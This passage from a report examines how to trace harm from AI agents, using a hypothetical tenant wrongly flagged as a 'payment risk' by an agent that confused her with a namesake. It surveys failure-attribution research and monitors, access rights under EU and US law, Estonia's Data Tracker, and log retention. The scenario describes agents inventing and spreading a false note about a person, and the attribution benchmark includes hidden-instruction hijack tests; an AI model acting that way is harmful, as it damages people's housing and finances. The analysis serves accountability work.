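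An even easier method is to ask a language model to predict how the team would have done without a given agent. Lu and colleagues found that such predictions disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases in PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft. The models mostly predicted success where the team without the agent failed, and GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini. A model's confident answer about what would have happened without the note is therefore weak evidence unless someone has run the test.

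### Finding the decisive step from a log

Often nobody can replay the events, so an investigator has only the record. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this situation, Who&When, which contains 184 failures by teams of AI agents. A step counts as a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such steps, the benchmark treats the earliest as the answer.

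The choice of rule could change which company gets the blame. In Ana's case, the earliest decisive error is the letting agency's search in E1. Shah's rule favours the latest step at which a new decision could still have prevented the harm, which might be the partner's decision to act on the note. Both rules are reasonable for finding a software fault, but neither was designed to choose between two companies.

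Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The best automatic method for each task named the responsible agent correctly in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer methods do better. Its own method, trained on about 2,500 other runs, examines the internal signals of an open model as the model reads a log.

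| Method | Correct step, automatically designed teams | Correct step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Jin and colleagues' trained method | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The best method in the table is wrong more than half the time. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, which might score higher.

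On Who&When Pro, a larger successor, Jin and colleagues' method found the right step 91.4% of the time after training on part of the same benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Luna reached 63.6%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already find nearly all the errors in them. But researchers created these failures by inserting one error into each run, which can leave clues. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), one set of runs contained no written reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning would find the error 99.7% of the time. High scores on such data may not carry over to mistakes that arise naturally.

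Many real failures may also have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. On benchmarks where few failures have a decisive step, the official answer is usually the point where the agent gave up, so a program that always names the last step scores very well without reading anything.

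### Asking a more specific question

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question an investigator wants answered. An agent's action may need explaining even if it succeeded, and different parts of it may have different sources. A system receives the action, the history before it and a question in ordinary language, and must find the step where the answer began and the steps that carried it forward. For the deposit demand in E5, "which policy did the agent follow?" leads to the partner's deposit rule, while "where did the words 'payment risk' come from?" leads to the letting agency's message.

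The researchers built a benchmark of 1,396 questions from simulated customer service and from tests in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an agent. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people reviewed them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 answers that both checked. At least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of all the answers, usually because another source was also plausible, and the reviewers settled these by discussion.

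The system works without access to the model that acted. It gives a small open model a choice between the real action and an alternative without the detail in question, then measures how strongly each part of the history affects that choice. It also favours parts of the history that resemble the question. Three small models rank the possible sources, and a fourth decides when they disagree. On 1,041 questions kept back for testing, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models that only read the log.

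| Question | New system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a particular detail come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure spread? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The new system does worst on the second type of question, which is Ana's main one. In 73.3% of its errors on such questions, it chose a later mention of the information instead of the first. For Ana, it might choose the message in E4 and miss the search in E1. Claude does much better but still gets about a third of these questions wrong.

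On Who&When, without further training, the system found the right step in 23.8% of failures by the automatically designed teams and 15.5% of those by the hand-built team. Liu and colleagues say that it traces the visible record and does not establish causes inside the model or assign responsibility to anyone. An investigator could use it to choose which steps to replay.

### Predicting failure and dividing responsibility

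Hu and colleagues also ran experiments, but on a different task from the one their formula describes. They trained monitors to read an agent's run in progress and estimate whether it was about to fail. They used four benchmarks, including tests of web browsing and customer service. The monitors ranked risky moments much better than chance, and better than a language model without special training.

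One version groups an agent's behaviour into states that a person can read. On the web browsing tasks, it assigned a risk of 0.51 to a badly aimed search and 0.52 to clicking repeatedly without typing. Such scores could help an operator stop a run before it does damage.

The researchers treat these results as early evidence that software can estimate causal contribution during a run. But estimating the chance of failure gives only the first of the formula's two probabilities. Estimating the second requires changing or removing a party's decisions, which the experiments did not do. For example, if an agent clicked the same button six times because the page was broken, the clicking would predict failure without causing it.

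In a worked example, the paper blames the developer of the agent's search skill for a bad search, and the company that runs the platform for a detour to an outside search engine. Both are plausible readings of the record. To test the first, someone would have to fix the skill, rerun the same tasks and count how many still failed.

The monitors also learned to predict failed tasks, not harm to other people. Most of the letting agency's sessions about Ana succeeded by the agency's standards, because the agent searched, ranked 40 applicants and shared the results with a partner. A monitor trained on task failures might have raised no alarm in any of these sessions.

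### Harm that builds up slowly

Suppose the letting agency sent its note to ten partners, and each partner's agent then lowered Ana's chance of an offer from 20% to 15%. If she applied to all ten and their decisions were otherwise independent, her chance of getting no offer would rise from 10.7% to 19.7%. If one partner had ignored the note, that chance would have been 18.5%, so each partner contributed only about 1.2 percentage points. The letting agency contributed 9 points, because without its note none of the partners would have marked her down.

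An investigator who looked at one partner would struggle to detect any effect. They would need about 900 replays with the note and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of telling a 15% offer rate from a 20% one at the usual level of statistical significance. In the original example, where the probability of a double deposit fell from 0.9 to 0.1, a handful of each would probably have been enough.

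Some gradual effects can't be traced to a list of decisions to replay. For example, an assistant that someone uses every day might slowly narrow the choices they consider. In such cases, Hu and colleagues argue for comparing the person's beliefs and choices with how they would have developed without the system, which calls for records from many people. They propose measuring how far a system narrows its users' choices, and having technical and social researchers agree on how large the effect must be to make institutions responsible.

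Such a study compares groups, so it could not show how much the system had affected Ana herself. Outcome homogenization measures whether bad results fall on the same people, but it cannot show who caused that pattern.

### Choices that no calculation makes

Hu and colleagues accept that technical systems cannot supply every part of their formula. People have to decide what each party should have foreseen, what authority it had and what it owed to others. The foresight condition also doesn't allow for degrees, so a company that should have seen a serious danger coming is treated the same as one that should have noticed a remote possibility.

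The framework lets people score each party separately on law, ethics, professional practice and other dimensions, then combine the scores using weights. Suppose the letting agency scored 0.7 on professional practice and 0.2 on law, and the partner scored 0.2 and 0.7. If practice had 80% of the weight, the letting agency's share would be 0.6 and the partner's 0.3. If law had 80%, the shares would be reversed, even though no new fact had emerged about what happened to Ana. Hu and colleagues reply that stating the weights openly lets people challenge them. This is better than hiding the choice, but a figure such as 0.6 can still look more like a measurement than it is.

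The formula also requires choosing what to compare the letting agency's note with. Without any note, the probability of a double deposit falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the agency's contribution is 0.8. But suppose the agency had instead written "possible court judgment, identity not checked", and the partner's agent would still have doubled the deposit with a probability of 0.6. Compared with that note, the agency's contribution is 0.3. Replays could estimate both figures, but which one to use depends on whether the agency owed it to Ana to check her date of birth or only to warn that nobody had.

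## What does the law let an affected person see?

An investigator needs an agent's trace to replay its run, and the letting agency has no obvious reason to give Ana its traces. What she can demand depends largely on where she and the agencies are. In the European Union, she can ask almost any organisation that holds data about her the same questions. In the United States, her rights vary with the state, the type of company and the type of decision.

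### Asking a company what it holds

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Ana can ask an organisation whether it is using data about her and get a copy of it. She can also ask what the data is for, how long the organisation will keep it, who has received it and, if she did not supply it herself, where it came from. Requests are normally free. The organisation has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex.

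The controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data, must answer the request. For E1 to E4 that is the letting agency. The model vendor usually handles the data on the agency's behalf, so it has to help the agency answer but does not respond to Ana directly. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so Ana could not make the same request to a neighbour whose private assistant keeps notes about her.

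Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that this includes opinions and assessments. The "payment risk" note and the 19th place in the ranking are therefore data about Ana, even though the agent made up the note and it does not contain her name. The court judgment is about another person with the same name, but it became data about Ana too when the agency attached it to her file. The agency could black out details that would harm the other person's privacy.

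The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that people who ask who received their data are entitled to the recipients' actual identities. The case began when a man asked Austria's postal service who had received his data, and it told him only that it passed data to business customers for marketing. A company may give categories of recipients instead of identities only if it cannot identify the recipients or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The letting agency therefore could not answer Ana with "partners in the property sector".

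Ana can also trace the information back to its source by asking the partner agency where it came from. The partner agency must tell her whatever it knows, and its message log contains the letting agency's name. Tracing through a vendor's logs could not reach the letting agency because its session was already over, but an access request doesn't depend on the session still being open.

In principle, Ana should not have to ask. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets someone's data from elsewhere must tell that person what data it has and where it came from. If it uses the data to contact them, it must give them this information no later than its first message. The email in E5 should therefore have named the letting agency as a source, unless Ana already had that information.

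### Records of who looked

A copy of Ana's file would show her the judgment and the note, but not necessarily that an agent had read the note while ranking her. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Pankki S* (2023) helps with steps that such a copy may not show. The case concerned an employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21* (2023), he learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his data several times in late 2013. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why.

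The bank's reason for the checks was similar to Ana's story. Somebody with the man's surname owed money to one of his clients at the bank, and the bank wanted to know whether he was the debtor and had a conflict of interest. It said the checks had cleared him.

The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the lookups. He was not entitled to his colleagues' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the bank had to take the colleagues' rights into account. Bird & Bird's *CJEU subject access case* explains that staff who follow the organisation's instructions do not count as recipients, so a person cannot rely on *Österreichische Post* to identify them. The ruling on the lookups changed practice in some places. Denmark's regulator had previously treated log files as a security tool outside the right of access, according to Mondaq's *Insight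 into personal data processing includes log files*.

In E3, the ruling would let Ana find out that the letting agency had used her data on a certain date to rank applicants. She might not have known there was a ranking. *Pankki S* concerned human staff, but its reasoning about dates and purposes does not depend on whether a person or an AI agent consulted the data, and an agent has no privacy to weigh against Ana's. The letting agency could argue that a list of every file its agent opened goes beyond what she needs, but she would probably still be entitled to the dates and purposes.

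The harder, practical problem is that the agency first has to find the traces that concern Ana. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, amended it in 2025 so that an organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. An operator with millions of unindexed tool calls might argue that searching them all would be unreasonable and disproportionate.

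### Explanations of automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

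Whether E3 is covered depends on how the agency used the agent's ranking. If it automatically offered viewings to the ten highest-ranked applicants, the ranking determined that Ana would not see the flat. If an employee read all 40 applications and treated the ranking as one factor among several, the decision was not solely automated. The deposit demand in E5 is easier to classify as automated, though the partner could argue that a larger deposit doesn't affect Ana seriously enough to be covered.

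*SCHUFA* (2023) may bring writing and sharing the note within the rule, although this looks even less like a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to decide whether to offer people loans. The Court of Justice held that producing a score was an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to or refusing a contract. The partner's agent relied heavily on the letting agency's note. A court would have to decide whether a two-word note counts in the same way as a calculated probability.

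*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Explaining how far different data would have changed the outcome (a counterfactual explanation) might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

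The partner could comply by telling Ana that without the note she would have paid the normal deposit. To find out why the note existed, she would still have to ask where it came from and send a second request to the letting agency.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act deals with the records themselves. Its duties mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III.

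| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | What Ana gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, the company that develops the system | Build it to log events automatically | Nothing directly |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Nothing directly |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Nothing directly |
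| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them | Notice |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | An explanation, if she asks |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not require a field for the person affected. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the match. A similar rule for E1 would have required a record of which details of Ana's application matched the judgment and whether anyone verified them.

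Six months may also be too short. It would have covered the 83 days between the Medicare access and OpenAI's email. But if the letting agency ranked Ana in January, it could delete the log of that ranking in July, and she might not hear from the partner until September. Other laws can require a different period. Data protection law, for example, limits how long an organisation may keep personal data.

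The right in Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. It also covers decisions that a person made on the basis of a system's output, so an employee's signature would not remove it. But it applies only to listed uses with a legal or similarly significant effect, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Annex III lists assessing creditworthiness but does not specifically mention choosing tenants. The Act's introduction includes housing among the services that a credit assessment can affect, so an agent that judges whether applicants can pay the rent may well qualify. An agent that only checks whether forms are complete probably does not. An agency that puts a general-purpose agent to a listed use can take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

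None of the high-risk duties in the table's first four rows applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It also describes a grace period under which many systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

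It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have started to apply in August. However, the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the classification rules are in Chapter III. Someone who relied on Article 86 today would have to persuade a court that a system can be high-risk before those rules apply.

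### Notices and files in the United States

The closest American equivalent for Ana is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If a landlord rejects an applicant or asks for a larger deposit than usual because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau or tenant-screening company, the landlord must tell the applicant and name the agency. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute mistakes in it.

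This notice could expose the whole problem at E3, when Ana lost the flat, depending on where the judgment came from. If the letting agency's agent bought it from a tenant-screening company, the letting agency would have to tell Ana that a report had contributed to her rejection and who supplied it. If the agent found the same judgment through an ordinary web search, she would get no notice, because no consumer reporting agency was involved. The note in E4 would probably not require a notice either, because a letting agency that occasionally shares applicants is not normally in the business of supplying reports.

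Ana can also ask a consumer reporting agency for everything in her file. The agency must tell her the sources of most of the information and who obtained a report about her in the past year, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. This gives her a history of her data, but only at that one agency, and it doesn't cover what customers do with the reports they receive.

California's privacy law applies to a wider range of information. Residents can ask a business for the specific data it holds about them, including conclusions it has drawn, so the "payment risk" note should appear. But the business only has to give the categories of sources and recipients, whereas European law requires the recipients' names. Oregon is an exception among the states, since its residents can ask for a list of specific third parties. California's law applies only to larger businesses and those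 that deal heavily in personal data, so a small letting agency would not have to answer.

From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the California law must give people notice before using automated technology for significant decisions and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. On request, they must explain the technology's logic, its output for that person and how they used the output. Significant decisions include those about housing. But the rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment and the decision leads to someone getting or being denied something. Losing the flat after E3 fits that description better than paying a double deposit after E5.

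Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. That law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, so it can apply even when a human makes the decision. It requires notice, explanations, record-keeping and human review. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares these rights to those under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

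The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must issue detailed rules on disclosure by then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Companies' duties begin in January, but enforcement may not start then. The AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's legislation in court, and an undated LawFuel article reports that a pause on enforcement also covers the new law. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement, and xAI does not have to file that request until after the state has finished its rules.

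### A register with most entries left out

Ana can use all these rights only if she suspects something or a company recognises that it owes her a notice. A standing register would instead let her look up what had happened to her data. American health care has had a limited version since 2003 under HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law.

A patient can ask a hospital, doctor or insurer for an accounting of disclosures, a list of each time in the past six years that it gave their health information to anyone outside the organisation. Each entry has the date, the recipient, the purpose and a brief description of the information. The organisation has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days. The first list in any 12 months is free.

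The exclusions keep most of what happens to a medical record off the list. The list omits disclosures for treatment, payment and the organisation's own operations, such as quality checks and staff training, as well as disclosures that the patient authorised or that were made for national security. It also omits every lookup by the organisation's own staff, because the rules treat those as uses, not disclosures.

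Suppose a hospital's AI agent opens a patient's record 200 times in a year. It summarises test results for the doctor, sends claims to the insurer and checks whether staff followed procedures. None of this would appear on the list the patient receives, so the list could be accurate but empty. If the agent emailed the record to the wrong company, the list should include that disclosure, but it would do so only if somebody at the hospital had noticed it.

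Congress tried to close part of the gap in 2009 by requiring the list to cover treatment, payment and operations when the information came from an electronic record. In 2011, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed going further with a separate access report covering three years. It would have listed everyone, including staff, who had opened a patient's electronic record, with the date and time. The report would also have described what each person looked at and whether they changed it, if the system had that information.

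Hospitals and insurers objected strongly. They argued that many of their systems could not produce such a report, that combining logs from dozens of systems would be expensive, and that naming staff could put them at risk from angry patients. They also pointed out that very few patients asked for the existing list. An advisory group recommended a more gradual approach in 2013, and in 2018 the department announced it intended to withdraw the proposal.

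Low demand is a reasonable objection to an expensive system, but it is weak evidence about what patients would do with a better one. Someone who suspects a colleague of reading their record has no reason to request a list that leaves out colleagues. The cost also came partly from the age of the systems. A hospital in 2011 had to collect logs from systems that weren't designed to share them, but an operator setting up agents now could choose a common format and record a patient identifier with each tool call.

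### Estonia's Data Tracker

Estonia offers something closer to the rejected access report, for government databases. Its Data Tracker has been on the state website, eesti.ee, since 2017 and in the state's phone app since late 2025. Residents can log in and see which public bodies have looked at their data, when and for what purpose, without sending a request to each one.

The tracker works because Estonia gives each person one identification code. Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues (2026), in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the government's explanation of a bill to make the tracker compulsory, describe the process:

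1. The resident logs in with an electronic identity and chooses filters, such as a period.
2. The tracker sends the resident's code to every connected database.
3. Each database searches its own logs for that code.
4. The tracker displays the results together.

The logs mostly stay in their original databases until somebody requests them, and the shared code avoids most of the guesswork in linking records. The databases send their results over X-Road, the network that Estonian institutions use to exchange data. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each database owner must build its own connection following a common specification, so that residents see all results in the same format.

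*Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that only 22 of the more than 300 databases the bill would cover have joined so far. These include the population register and health data, which people probably care about more than most. The government approved the bill on 26 November and sent it to parliament. If it passes, the last databases will have until the end of 2030 to connect, and residents will be able to see each entry for three years. Sepp and colleagues chose three years to match the time limit for claiming compensation from the state, but databases whose own rules set a shorter period will follow those rules.

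The bill requires the body that asked for the data to supply the entry, because that body knows why it asked. When a private company receives data, the database that released it supplies the entry, so that the record doesn't depend on the company. An investigating body can withhold an entry while secrecy is necessary but must release it afterwards. The duty doesn't cover databases that contain state secrets, aren't connected to X-Road, or don't use Estonian identification codes.

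Some gaps would remain even with full coverage. RmIT, the Finance Ministry's IT centre, pointed out in *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025) that officials make most of their lookups inside their own systems, while many X-Road queries are automatic exchanges between computers. A tracker based on X-Road could therefore list many automatic checks and miss an official browsing records in an internal system. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, an undated research project outline, lists other limits. Users could not see which details a query had covered, or whether a person or a system had made it. The second limit would matter for AI agents, because a resident could not tell whether an agent or an official had opened their file.

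The tracker also does not follow data after it arrives. Plantera notes in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* that the tracker does not show how private businesses use people's information, except when those businesses help provide a public service. If a company's agent received a record, wrote a note about it and sent the note to ten partners, the resident would see only one entry, for the original transfer.

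Evidence of the tracker's effect is encouraging but mostly anecdotal. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) quotes the responsible minister as saying it had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. In Plantera's interview, an official from the data protection regulator describes a typical case in which a doctor looks up a neighbour who is not a patient. Fines are usually no more than €100, and the official thinks the main benefit is that staff know people can see what they do. That is plausible, but these accounts don't compare the number of improper lookups before and after a database joined the tracker.

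The government has also enforced the tracker by restricting access to data. It let investigators use a register of sensitive bank information on condition that, from 1 October 2026, account holders could see the queries. The police and the security service missed the deadline. Daily Baltic reports in *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026) that the justice ministry then asked the register's operator to shut them out. The tax authority and bailiffs kept their access because they had connected in time. A similar condition for AI agents might bar an operator's agents from a database unless the operator reports its lookups.

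But this kind of tracker would handle E1 badly. If the letting agency's agent searched a court register by name and opened the namesake's judgment, the register would log the lookup under the namesake's code. The namesake would see a lookup by a letting agency they had never contacted, while Ana, whose file the agent changed, would see no record of it.

### Do the rights add up to one history?

Each right covers something different, and Ana's history falls under several of them. Article 22 and the American notices apply to decisions, so they do not clearly cover a memory note or a message between agents. Article 15, credit files and the HIPAA list each cover a single data holder. The AI Act applies to a list of high-risk uses. Estonia's tracker comes closest to being organized around a person, but it covers lookups in public databases, not what an agent did next. No provision plainly requires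 anyone to combine these records into one history for Ana.

Someone could reasonably reply that the GDPR already comes close, because a person can use its rights one after another. For Ana, the results could look like this:

| Event | What she could ask for | Whom she would ask | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Her file and the source of the judgment | Letting agency | The original search results |
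| E2 | All assessments of her | Letting agency | The note, if nobody searches the agent's memory |
| E3 | Her rank, and when and why the agent used her data | Letting agency | The log, if the agency has deleted it |
| E4 | The source of the note, then its recipients | Partner agency, then letting agency | Recipients that the agency cannot identify |
| E5 | An explanation of the deposit | Partner agency | Why the note existed |
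| E6 | When and why the agency deleted data | Letting agency | The deleted contents |

Two well-answered requests could therefore give Ana most of the table that opened this report. A third, to the search provider, might recover the results that E6 deleted. Sent one after another, the three requests would take three months if each company answered in a month, or nine if each took the full extension.

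This is a strong reply when the operators are known, keep good records and answer honestly. It also improves on a central register because nobody has to store Ana's whole history in one place before she needs it. But it needs a visible event, such as E5, to start from. If the partner had never contacted her, she would have had no reason to write to anyone. Scott Shambaugh saw such an event but could not have sent a request because he did not know who ran the agent.

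The work also grows with the number of companies. If the letting agency had sent its note to ten partners, it would have to name all ten, and Ana would have to write to each one and compare the answers herself. The namesake is in a worse position because companies have passed on the namesake's judgment as Ana's. An agency that searched for the namesake's own details might truthfully report that it had found no file on them.

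In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that could make repeated requests riskier. It would let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The wider package was still going through the EU's legislative process in July, when Sepp and colleagues published their explanation. Ana wants to correct a false record, which is a data protection purpose, but she also wants her deposit back. A company that preferred not to answer could cite the deposit as grounds for refusing, and Ana would have to argue that her request was about the false record.

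## Can such records be kept without watching everyone?

The letting agency could use an index of people to find out what its agents did to Ana, but an insurer, a thief or an ex-partner who got into the index could also see which flats she applied for, what agents wrote about her and whom they told. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because logging identifiers and saving content for later review can themselves amount to surveillance.

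The index would also have to cover people who never dealt with the agency. Suppose the agency handles 1,000 applications a year. Each application names an employer and a former landlord, and each search returns records about three other people with the applicant's name. A complete index could then cover 6,000 people, 5,000 of whom had never applied. The agent memory service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, files each record under an "actor", meaning whoever interacts with the agent, so it isn't organised around these other people, and neither are the log formats described earlier.

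*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a complete agent log as a high-value target, since it may hold the whole task, the agent's reasoning and any personal data the agent retrieved. Protecting the log against tampering adds to this risk by making entries hard to remove. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) notes that deleting an entry breaks the chain of digests, so entries tend to stay in the log for years.

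### What data protection law requires

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) limits such records. Under data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. But the organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is hard to do without records.

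These principles don't set a fixed retention period. Keeping traces for a few months is fairly easy to justify, because finding out how a wrong entry got into an applicant's file is a reasonable purpose and people may take months to notice the effects. Keeping the full text of every search for ten years in case somebody complains would be much harder to defend.

Article 11 of the GDPR, *Processing which does not require identification*, covers organisations that have no need to know whose data they hold. They do not have to keep or collect extra information to identify people merely to comply with the GDPR. If such an organisation can show that it cannot tell which records are Ana's, it must tell her so where possible. Her rights to see, correct and delete the data then do not apply unless she supplies details that identify her. Under the accompanying recital, which the law firm Mishcon de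 Reya reproduces, the organisation should not refuse such details.

The letting agency could not use Article 11 for its applicant files, because it has to know who its applicants are. It might be able to use Article 11 for a trace store that contains only session numbers. Ana could then supply the address of the flat and the hour she applied, and the agency would have to look again. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Article 11 reflects the idea that organisations may not use the GDPR as an excuse to collect more data than they need. An operator that wants to index everyone its agents affect therefore needs a better reason than the chance of an access request, and repairing its agents' mistakes could be one.

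### How long the copies last

Whether anyone can still find E1 after the clean-up in E6 depends largely on settings that the agency chose before Ana applied.

By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. For agents that run on its own service, it also keeps working data until the customer deletes it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic by default does not keep the content of ordinary model calls, except for 30 days with its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. It normally keeps transcripts of the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. If its safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the content for up to two years. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* adds that it may keep the safety scores for up to seven years.

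Cloud companies that offer these models set their own retention rules. Google Cloud may keep prompts for up to 90 days if its filters flag them. It keeps everything sent to certain advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that prevents any storage of prompts and responses, but customers who choose it need special approval to use models that require retention, including Claude Fable 5.2.

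"Zero data retention" means that the vendor does not store prompts or responses after it has answered. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to customers they approve, and it does not cover most hosted agents, because those services have to store a session to continue it. There are exceptions for legal duties and some flagged content, and Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety checks. These terms apply only to the vendor's copy, so the letting agency could have such an agreement and still save every trace itself.

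Many operators store their traces with another company. LangChain's *Manage billing in your account* lists two standard retention periods for its tracing service, 14 days or, at a higher price, 180 days. Datadog keeps traces of language-model applications for 15 days by default and up to 90 on some plans. Langfuse deletes nothing until the customer sets a limit. Microsoft keeps audit logs of its workplace assistant, Copilot, for 180 days by default.

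Suppose E1 happens on day 0, the deposit demand arrives on day 40, the clean-up runs on day 45 and Ana asks for her records on day 60. The table shows which copies of E1 would remain, depending on the services the agency used.

| Possible copy of E1 | Period | On day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Query sent through Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* search tool | Up to 3 days | Gone |
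| Standard trace at LangChain | 14 days | Gone |
| Trace at Datadog, default setting | 15 days | Gone |
| Ordinary model calls in OpenAI's abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Gone |
| Search results in the agency's files | Until E6 | Gone |
| Extended trace at LangChain | 180 days | Available |
| Microsoft Copilot audit log | 180 days | Shows which files the assistant opened |
| Transcript of an agent hosted by Anthropic | Until the customer deletes it | Available unless E6 deleted it too |
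| Trace at Langfuse with no deletion limit | Indefinite | Stored, but the cheapest cloud plan shows only 30 days |

With the shorter periods, the evidence would have been gone before the deposit demand reached Ana, even if nobody had run a clean-up. The 180-day copies would survive, but a 180-day setting alone may not satisfy the AI Act's six-month minimum once it applies, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days.

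Copies can also outlast the official retention period. LangChain's *Data retention* explains that the service deletes a trace's inputs and outputs when the trace expires but may keep some metadata indefinitely. A copy that someone has added to a test dataset has no expiry date. The agency could therefore still have the judgment in a test set long after telling Ana that the original was gone.

Deleting one person's data can require an index too. A LangChain customer can delete traces by trace ID or by tags such as a user number. To erase every trace about Ana, the agency would have to search for them unless it had already tagged them with something that identified her.

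### Ways to limit what the records reveal

**Keyed pseudonyms.** The agency can replace Ana's identifier with a code. An ordinary digest is too weak, because an outsider can calculate the digests of likely identifiers and look for a match. There are at most a billion nine-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tried a million a second would finish in 17 minutes. A keyed digest adds a secret:

Pseudonym = HMAC(secret key, identifier)

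HMAC is a standard method for mixing a key into a digest. The same identifier always gives the same code, so the agency can collect Ana's records without storing her name beside them. A thief without the key cannot test guesses, though the agency can still calculate anyone's code. Small spelling differences produce unrelated codes, so someone has to decide which records match before the codes are created. If both agencies used the same key, they could combine their files on everybody. Separate keys would prevent that, but would also prevent an investigator from seeing that two codes both meant Ana.

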